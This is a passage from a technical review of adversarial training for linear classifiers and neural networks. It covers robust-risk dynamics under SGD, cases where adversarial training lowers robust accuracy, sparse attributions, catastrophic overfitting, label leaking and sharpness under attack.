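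−2η·(w − w_rob)·∇R_rob + 2η²·v·R_rob.

The first term is the progress of the average step, and it goes to zero as w approaches w_rob. The second comes from the random direction of individual steps, and it stays positive because R_rob does. The distance therefore shrinks only if η is below (w − w_rob)·∇R_rob/(v·R_rob). This limit is zero at the optimum, so no constant learning rate can guarantee that the distance keeps shrinking until w reaches w_rob. The last column of the table shows the limit falling, since w_rob = w* at this budget.

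Sabelli also studies two adaptive schedules. The Polyak step size is always half the limit above and reduces the distance to w_rob fastest, while exact line search reduces the robust risk fastest. If the features have very unequal variances, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule, though a large λ narrows the difference. Neither schedule is practical, since both require knowing w* or the data distribution.

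### What fixes the limit

At a constant rate, SGD ends up fluctuating around a ridge solution. If ρ converges, the average weight in a direction with variance v_j approaches

v_j/(v_j + λ) times its true value,

where λ is the ridge strength at the limiting ρ. Directions with variance far above λ keep nearly all their weight, and those far below it lose nearly all of theirs. Sabelli assumes that ρ converges and supports this with simulations.

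A fixed-point equation determines the limit of ρ. For independent features of variance 1 it reads

ρ² = (1 − p)/λ² + p, with p = η·(1 + 2ε√(2/π)·ρ + ε²ρ²)/(2M(1 + λ)).

Here p is the share of the squared error that comes from the fluctuations, and the rest comes from ridge shrinkage. At ε = 0.3, the solution implies a typical residual of 0.067 for η = 0.3 and 0.022 for η = 0.1, on targets of typical size 1. Clean training would reach zero residual at either rate.

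As η goes to zero, the fluctuations disappear and two thresholds for the budget remain. With features of variance 1 they are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25:

- Up to 0.80, the limit is w* itself. The term in √(2R) gives the robust risk a kink at w*, and a small budget can't pull the weights off it.
- Between the thresholds, the limit is a shrunken version of w*. At ε = 1, λ is 1 and the limit is w*/2.
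- From 1.25 upwards, all the weights go to zero.

Unequal variances can lower the first threshold a lot. If two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01 and equal true weights, the first threshold drops to 0.11, while the second stays near 1.25.

### How much of this carries over to logistic regression

Sabelli's general theorem covers logistic regression on two Gaussian classes, and in one simulation the risk approaches the predicted curve as d grows. The effective learning rate, the thresholds and the fixed-point equation are all for least squares with a single class.

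Part of the ridge interpretation does survive. Suppose yx = μ + z, where z is Gaussian noise with covariance K, and the classifier has no intercept. Stein's lemma, which gives E[z·f(w·z)] = Kw·E[f′(w·z)] for Gaussian z, turns the learning signal into

s̄·μ − c·Kw − (s̄ε/‖w‖)·w,

where s̄ is the average slope on perturbed inputs and c is the average of s(1 − s) over them. Setting this to zero shows that the robust minimiser points in the direction

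(K + λI)⁻¹μ, with λ = s̄ε/(c‖w‖),

as long as ε is smaller than ‖μ‖. Clean training gives K⁻¹μ, which strongly favours features with little noise. With means (1, 0.1) and variances (1, 0.01), the clean weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. If λ were 0.3, the ratio would be about 2.4 to 1 in favour of the first feature. With equal variances, the attack changes only the length of w.

This only gives the end point. For logistic regression, the path still requires solving the differential equations numerically.

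### An attack that removes the signal

Streaming SGD uses fresh data at every step, so it can't fit the noise in a small training set. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, instead study training sets with fewer examples than features. They prove that adversarial training can then make a linear classifier less robust to the attack it was trained on.

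In their model the first feature is exactly yr/2, so it always determines the label. The other d − 1 features are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The number of examples n is less than d − 1, so a classifier can also separate the training set using the noise features alone. The attack is directed, meaning it concentrates on the information about the class. Here it shifts only the first feature, by less than r/2, so the true class never changes. They give stickers on traffic signs and motion blur on a photographed bird as real-world analogues.

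Let ε_tr be the budget in training and ε_te the budget at test time. When the first weight is positive, the descent step on an attacked example is

s(m′)·(r/2 − ε_tr, yx̃),

where x̃ holds the noise features. The attack removes part of the useful component and leaves all of the noise. With r = 12, σ = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 50, the average of yx̃ over the training set has a length of about 4.5. The useful component is 6 without an attack but only 2 at ε_tr = 4, so noise then dominates the average step if the slopes are equal.

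The classifier that training converges to has the same flaw. Let κ be the largest Euclidean margin that the noise features alone can achieve on the training set, and let θ be the unit vector that achieves it.

1. A unit weight vector (p, qθ), with p and q not negative, has a smallest attacked margin of p(r/2 − ε_tr) + qκ.
2. This is largest when p and q are proportional to r/2 − ε_tr and κ, so the robust max-margin direction is proportional to (r/2 − ε_tr, κθ).
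3. On new data, the noise features add random noise of standard deviation σκ to the score. In terms of the normal distribution function Φ, the error under a test attack is therefore

Φ(−(r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te)/(σκ)).

The error rises with ε_tr for every ε_te below r/2, including zero. With many more features than examples, κ is about σ√((d − n)/n), because the max-margin solution gives nearly every example the same margin. For the settings above and ε_te = 4, this estimate gives:

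| Training budget ε_tr | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 32% |

Clarysse and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on the estimate of κ. At ε_tr = 4, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error under attack rises by at least 9 percentage points.

They explain the harm by splitting the error under attack into clean error and susceptibility, the share of predictions that an attack can change. They argue that adversarial training lowers susceptibility but raises clean error by more. But in the table, susceptibility rises from 0.3% to about 18% at ε_tr = 4. The explanation fits better when the signal is weaker. With r = 6 and ε_te = 2.5, the formula predicts that susceptibility falls from 40% at ε_tr = 1 to 21% at ε_tr = 2.5, while clean error rises from 8% to 37%.

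The number of examples matters through κ. With d = 10,000, ε_tr = 4.5 and ε_te = 4, the same estimate gives these errors under attack:

| Examples | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 42% |
| 200 | 4.3% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 25% |
| 2,000 | 0.0% | 6.7% |

The gap is widest at an intermediate training set size, because clean training also fails with very few examples. In this model, more data reduces the harm from adversarial training but never turns it into a benefit. Once the noise features can no longer separate the training set, both methods put all their weight on the first feature and make no errors.

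### The same data under other attacks

These results are consistent with the convergence theorems, in which adversarial training speeds up progress towards a large margin. Clarysse and colleagues start from such a theorem, since they take the robust max-margin direction as the end point of training. But they measure error on new examples, and a large margin on 50 training examples can come from noise features that don't help classify new ones.

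The attack matters as much as the sample size. Changing only the attack in the first example, with d = 1,000, n = 50 and a training budget of 1, gives these limits:

| Attack in training | Limiting direction | Error under a directed attack of size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, κθ) | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 | (6, κθ) | 0.3% |
| Directed, or ℓ1 | (5, κθ) | 1.1% |
| ℓ∞ | first feature only | 0% |

As before, the ℓ2 attack does not change the limiting direction. An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker applies the full budget to the feature with the largest weight, which here is the useful one. Clarysse and colleagues prove that their theorem extends to this case.

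The ℓ∞ attack removes the noise instead. In a sample of 50, the strongest of the 999 noise features has an apparent strength of about 0.5 by chance. A budget of 1 exceeds this, so giving weight to any noise feature lowers the robust margin. The useful feature has strength 6, so giving it weight still raises the margin. This is the same feature threshold, applied to strengths in the training sample.

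Whether the gradient bias helps therefore depends on whether the attack takes more from the signal or from the noise. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* can describe this balance through its attack matrix. The directed attack is the extreme case, in which the attacker can perturb inputs only along the signal. In the same line of work, *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives high-dimensional asymptotics and generalisation bounds, and *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies attacks that leave the true class unchanged.

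Clarysse and colleagues found the same dependence on the attack in deep networks. They trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and let the attacker blur the bird or change its brightness. For motion blur, adversarial training raised the error under attack with 20 training images and lowered it with 50. Early stopping did not remove the harm. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, which don't target the bird, adversarial training helped even with few images.

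## Experiments on linear models and on networks

Most experiments on linear models test a consequence of the perturbed gradient, such as a larger margin or sparser weights. Experiments on deep networks show how much of the linear analysis still holds when the score is not a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Attacking a trained logistic regression

When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their 3-versus-7 classifier with FGSM at ε = 0.25, its error rose from 1.6% to 99%. This result tests the dual-norm formula for the attacked margin. Because FGSM is exact for a linear classifier, the two error rates also show that at least 97.4% of the test digits were classified correctly with a geometric ℓ∞ margin of at most 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range. The model was attacked only after training, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training on the attack.

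A linear classifier is robust to a perturbation if the sign of its score stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that linear models lack the capacity to resist adversarial perturbations, since a linear score can't be constant around each training point and still differ between points, but robustness doesn't require a constant score. Balcan and colleagues' linear classifier for the digits 0 and 1 reached about 80% robust accuracy at almost the same perturbation budget. Those digits are easier to tell apart than 3 and 7, so the result doesn't show how much robustness the 3-versus-7 classifier could have gained.

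### Gradient descent on four points

Li and colleagues tested their convergence theorems on a dataset of four points in the plane. The points, multiplied by their labels, are (−0.5, 1), (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1) and (2, 1). The max-margin direction is (0, 1), and all four points lie at the maximum margin of 1. The team ran clean gradient descent with step size 1 and ℓ2 adversarial training with step size 0.1 and ε = 0.95, each for 25,000 steps.

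They present the results as curves, in which adversarial training is far ahead on the clean loss, the direction of the weights and their length. The dataset is simple enough to calculate approximate end points from the update rule with the exponential loss:

| After 25,000 steps | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 9.8 | 35 |
| Angle to the max-margin direction | 6.2° | 1.7° |
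| Average clean loss | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Average robust loss at ε = 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

The weight vector's direction improves almost entirely because the vector gets longer. In both runs the first weight ends up close to 1, while the second keeps growing, much faster with adversarial training. Clean training used a step size ten times as large, so the comparison, if anything, favored clean training.

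The run is still far from the limit that the theory describes. With γ − ε = 0.05, the weight vector should eventually be about 20 times as long as in clean training, but after 25,000 steps it is less than four times as long. The fast growth begins only after roughly 1/(η(γ − ε)²) steps, which is 4,000 here. The run has also made little progress on its training objective, the robust loss, which is still 0.12. A single budget and run length cannot test the 1/√T rate for the direction, because that theorem requires a different budget for each planned number of steps.

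Li and colleagues also ran an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 for 500,000 steps and compared it with an ℓ_q attack at q = 1,000. The two runs behaved almost identically, which supports their method of proving the ℓ∞ theorem by approximating that norm with a large finite q. The dataset can't test the theorem's more distinctive prediction, that an ℓ∞ attack changes the direction in which the weights settle, because the robust max-margin direction on these four points is (0, 1), the same as in clean training. On a dataset with a single example at (1, 0.5), the two directions would differ by about ten degrees at ε = 0.3.

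### Margins on circles and irises

Charles and colleagues measured how many steps training needs to reach a given margin. They drew 50 points for each class from circles of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and added the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to fix the maximum margin at 1. They started training from w = (0, 1), at right angles to the best direction, to show how each method recovers from a bad start. They also used two species from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, whose maximum margin is about 1.22. On both datasets, they trained logistic regression with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

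On both datasets, adversarial training quickly reached a margin of about ε and then slowed down. This is consistent with the convergence theory, in which the slopes stay large only until every margin exceeds ε. Larger budgets generally gave larger margins at a given step, and the robust loss fell at a rate of roughly 1/t. SGD produced nearly the same curves as full gradient descent, except that the margin was noisy on the Iris data.

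Charles and colleagues were more surprised that adversarial training also lowered the clean loss faster than clean training did. This is consistent with the algebra, because the attack raises the slopes and therefore lengthens the steps. But part of the gap may come from the tuning, because they chose the step size separately for each budget from values no larger than 0.1. On the circles, the logistic loss has a curvature of at most about 1.1, so clean gradient descent would lower the loss at every step with any step size below about 1.8. A clean run with a larger step size would have been a stronger baseline.

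### Sparse attributions in logistic regression

Chalasani and colleagues tested whether adversarial training removes weak features, as their theorem about the expected update suggests. They measured attributions, which divide a model's output among its input features. Their main method, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients with respect to the input along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. These aren't the training gradients with respect to the weights. For logistic regression with a baseline of zero and no intercept, feature i receives the share

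w_i·x_i / (w·x)

of the total, so sparse weights give sparse attributions.

They measured sparseness with the Gini index of the absolute attributions. The index is 0 when every feature has the same attribution and close to 1 when a single feature has all of it. If k of d features share the total equally and the others get nothing, the index is 1 − k/d. They then compared each model with one trained on clean data without a penalty:

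| Dataset | Training | Gain in Gini index | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5 |
| Mushroom | L1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Spambase | L1 penalty, λ = 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The Mushroom dataset describes about 8,100 mushrooms by 22 categorical features, which the model uses to classify each mushroom as edible or inedible. Coding each possible value as a separate 0-or-1 feature gives about 120 inputs, only 22 of which are non-zero for any one mushroom. A gain of 0.06 corresponds to about 7 of the 22 active features dropping out, although it is small relative to the full range of the index. Spambase has 4,601 emails and 57 numerical features, and its gain of 0.17 corresponds to about 10 features dropping out.

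The similarity between the two methods fits the effective L1 penalty derived earlier. If the average slope under attack is 0.2, then ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.02 pull the weights toward zero equally strongly. Chalasani and colleagues nevertheless claim that adversarial training gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparseness on every dataset, and they support this with curves over several budgets and penalties. The advantage looks slight in the table's Spambase results, where the L1 penalty achieves most of the gain in sparseness with a ninth of the loss in accuracy.

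These experiments also depart from the theorem's assumptions. The values of each mushroom feature are mutually exclusive, so they aren't independent. Chalasani and colleagues trained the models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, while the theorem describes plain SGD. The sparseness therefore seems not to depend on the exact assumptions, but it doesn't confirm the feature threshold. On Mushroom, several features that mattered to the clean model had essentially no effect on the adversarially trained one, but the paper doesn't compare these features' strengths with ε. Plotting each final weight against its feature's strength would show whether the weights vanish where the theorem predicts.

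Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with a decreasing convex loss, the robust loss equals the clean loss plus the largest total attribution that any allowed shift can produce. The attributions divide the change in the loss among the features, and the total adds up their absolute values. The worst-case perturbation moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no contributions cancel and their total is exactly the rise in the loss. Penalising attributions that change under small shifts is therefore the same as adversarial training. This equality holds whether or not the weights become sparse.

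### Sparse attributions in networks

The resemblance to an L1 penalty disappears in deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues repeated the comparison on three image datasets with convolutional networks and PGD attacks:

| Dataset | Gain from the attack | Gain from the L1 penalty | Loss of accuracy, attack / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 / 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 / 3.4 |
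| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 out of 255 | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57 / 1.51 |

A first-order expansion suggests why. A small ℓ∞ attack on any smooth model raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. In a linear classifier, the input gradient is a multiple of the weight vector w, so shrinking it means shrinking the weights. A network can instead reduce its sensitivity to a pixel by making paths through different layers cancel, while the individual weights stay large. An L1 penalty acts on the weights rather than on the input gradient. Chalasani and colleagues similarly conclude that sparse attributions in a network needn't come from sparse weights, though their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

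CIFAR-10 gives the clearest comparison, because all of its models trained for 70,000 steps and the penalised model lost more accuracy than the adversarially trained one. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training ran for 100,000 steps, while clean training, with or without the penalty, ran for only 25,000, so the longer training could explain some of the difference. A second attribution method, DeepSHAP, gave similar results on these two datasets, with gains of 0.06 and 0.08 from adversarial training and less than 0.01 from the penalty.

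Li and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training speeds up convergence in networks, as they had found for linear models. They trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the MNIST digits 2 and 9, using adversarial examples made with 20 PGD steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 2.8 in ℓ2 norm or 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm. Loss and accuracy on the clean training set improved faster with adversarial training than with clean training, especially in the narrowest network. They suggest that wider networks have larger margins at the hidden layer and would need a larger budget to show the same gain.

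This is weak evidence that the linear mechanism carries over to networks. The learning rate was only 10⁻⁵, so anything that enlarged the gradients would have sped up training, and a higher learning rate might have sped up the clean runs too. The strength of the ℓ2 attack also depends on what "size 0.01" means. Twenty steps of Euclidean length 0.01 cover at most 0.2, or 7% of the budget. If each step moves every pixel by 0.01, its length is 0.28, and ten steps are enough to use the whole budget.

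### How linear an ordinary network is

FGSM works on deep networks because they are close to linear over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a maxout network's class scores on one image as they increased the size ε of an adversarial perturbation. The scores followed long straight segments, and the wrong predictions were stable over a wide range of ε.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether a linear classifier makes the same mistakes as a deep network. A shallow softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose response falls off with distance from stored centres, classified adversarial examples generated from a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network. The linear model therefore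 predicts the deep network's errors better than the strongly nonlinear RBF network does, but the RBF result shows that much of the agreement doesn't require a linear model.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports that control networks trained with random noise still had an error of 86–90% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which fits the linear calculation. For a unit with equal weights on all 784 pixels of an image, random noise at ε = 0.25 typically changes the output only about as much as an FGSM attack at ε = 0.009, so it's no surprise that training on the noise gave almost no protection.

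The linear account described the adversarially trained network less well. Examples made for the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than the 17.9% for FGSM examples made from its own gradients. An exact attack would find the worst perturbation of the allowed size, so examples made for another network could not do better. FGSM therefore missed some perturbations that worked, and 17.9% understates the network's error under the strongest attack. The gap doesn't prove that the network had become more curved, because with ten classes FGSM is inexact even for softmax regression.

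Adversarial training also raised accuracy on clean digits in one experiment and lowered it in another. Goodfellow and colleagues' large maxout network had a clean test error of 1.14% without adversarial training and 0.78% on average with it. At a similar perturbation budget, the MNIST network of Chalasani and colleagues lost 0.8 percentage points of clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM and kept half of the weight on the clean loss, while Chalasani and colleagues trained on PGD examples. Either difference might explain the opposite results.

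When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed a hidden layer instead of the image, networks with unbounded activations learned very large activations. This follows directly from the feature threshold. Scaling up the activations scales up their strengths while ε stays the same, so every feature with nonzero strength can pass the threshold. Scaling can't counter an attack on the image, because the training data fix the scale of the pixels.

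### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to iterative ones. Its accuracy on FGSM examples stays high or rises, while its accuracy under PGD falls to near zero, sometimes within a single pass through the data. This is called catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues observed with a step size of 2ε. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks appears even on the training data, whereas ordinary overfitting is a gap between training and test data.

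The cause is an input gradient that changes direction within the budget. Suppose that the score margin along the direction of the FGSM step is

1 − 8τ(1 − τ),

where τ is the share of the budget used so far.

1. At the clean input, τ = 0 and the margin is 1. The gradient shows the margin falling steeply.
2. FGSM takes the whole step at once and arrives at τ = 1, where the margin is again 1. The logistic loss is 0.31, the same as for the clean input.
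3. An iterative attack with steps of a quarter of the budget finds a margin of −0.5 at τ = 0.25 and −1 at τ = 0.5. The prediction is wrong at both points, and the loss at the second is 1.31.
4. Training on FGSM uses the gradient at τ = 1, where the loss slope is 0.27. At the worst point it is 0.73, so the example counts for only about a third as much as it should, and the update uses the wrong input.

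A network trained on FGSM, a one-step attack, can lower its loss by becoming robust throughout the perturbation budget, or by making its score fall within the budget and rise again at the one point that FGSM tests. The margin of a binary linear classifier falls in a straight line along the attack direction, so it can't rise again, and catastrophic overfitting is impossible when the classifier is trained with the logistic loss.

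In the CIFAR-10 networks of Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the cosine between nearby input gradients fell sharply when PGD accuracy collapsed. They also found the same collapse in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters. In an extreme case, one filter could make that network highly nonlinear over short distances. So the results for linear models can fail after a fairly small change to the model.

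Two remedies from that period fit this explanation. Wong and colleagues monitored accuracy under a short PGD attack on some of the training data and stopped training when that accuracy suddenly dropped. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a term to the loss that rewards aligned gradients, which prevented the collapse by keeping the network closer to linear within the budget. They also found that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse.

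### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found a related failure on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. After training on one-step attacks, their network was more accurate on the attacked images than on the clean ones. They called this label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step is regular enough for a network to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. To prevent this, they computed the attack from a label that the model predicts, such as the one it considers least likely, so that the perturbation no longer depends on the correct label.

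Part of this mechanism exists in linear models, which can learn the label from a fixed perturbation. But if the defender recomputes the attack at every step, the attack lowers every score margin, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Softmax regression has a slightly weaker guarantee. Its loss is convex in the input, so the loss after an FGSM step is at least the clean loss plus ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The attack therefore can't lower the average loss, though with three or more classes it can occasionally turn a wrong prediction into a right one. A network can do systematically better on attacked inputs than on clean ones only if it has curvature. High accuracy on FGSM examples is therefore good evidence of robustness for a binary linear classifier, but a network's accuracy has to be checked against another attack.

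### Sharpness under attack

In *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026), Feng and Paudice measured how the perturbed gradient changes as the weights move. They tracked the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Gradient descent with step size η is sure to lower a smooth loss as long as the sharpness stays below 2/η.

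Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that clean training of networks tends to raise the sharpness to 2/η and then keep it near that value, a pattern known as the edge of stability. Feng and Paudice used the same architectures and training set-up on CIFAR-10, with full-batch gradient descent and a squared loss. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with several step sizes.

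The clean runs followed the edge-of-stability pattern in every case but one, the fully connected network with a step size of 0.005. Under FGSM training, the sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. Training with ℓ2 attacks gave the same rise and decline. Feng and Paudice state that this pattern holds across attack methods. If the decline appeared only under FGSM, it could be a side effect of catastrophic overfitting, which FGSM training can cause.

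They computed the sharpness with the adversarial examples held fixed, although the examples change at every step, and this change alone might have produced the decline. To check, they trained the convolutional network on clean images and measured the sharpness on images with small random perturbations, redrawn at each step. The curve looked like that of clean training. Random perturbations are a limited control because, unlike an attack, they don't change systematically with the weights, but the result rules out the simplest explanation, that any change in the images at each step produces the decline.

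A linear classifier can't reproduce the contrast. With the squared loss, the second-derivative matrix of the loss at fixed inputs is the average of x′x′ᵀ, where x′ is the perturbed input. This matrix never changes in clean training, so the sharpness stays constant instead of rising and settling at 2/η. With the logistic loss on separable data, the sharpness eventually falls to zero with or without an attack, because the loss flattens as the margins grow.

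Feng and Paudice therefore analyse a model with two weights, p and q, whose product gives it some of a network's curvature. The model predicts q(p + z) from an input z. It is trained on one example, with input 0 and target 0, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. An attacker can shift the input by up to ε.

- Without an attack, the loss is zero whenever p or q is zero. From the starting points that they consider, gradient descent ends with p = 0 and a large q, where the sharpness is close to 2/η.
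- With an attack, the prediction can reach (|p| + ε)|q| in size. This is zero only if q = 0, so training has to shrink q. At the end the sharpness is (|p| + ε)², which they prove is of order η + ε².

For η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the sharpness is near 200 without an attack and of order 0.02 with one. The difference comes from the shrinkage term. Even when p is zero, the attacked prediction is ε|q|, so the gradient keeps pushing q towards zero. The same term appears in a linear classifier, but it causes a large change in sharpness only in this small nonlinear model. It is not known whether the term also explains the decline in full networks, and Feng and Paudice leave the search for a general mechanism to future work.

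### Measuring the gradient bias

None of these experiments measures the gradient bias itself. Sharpness describes how quickly the perturbed gradient changes as the weights change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compute the cosine similarity between gradients with respect to the input, and Chalasani and colleagues compute attributions for the trained model. Comparing two training runs doesn't isolate the bias either, because their weights differ after the first few steps.

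The measurement would take little compute for logistic regression. For example, one could compute the average gradient with and without the attack at chosen points in a training run on Spambase, then split the difference into its reweighting and shrinkage terms. The relative size of these terms over a real dataset depends on the distribution of score margins, which changes during training. Computing the same two averages for a network, both at the same weights, would show how far the network departs from the linear formula.
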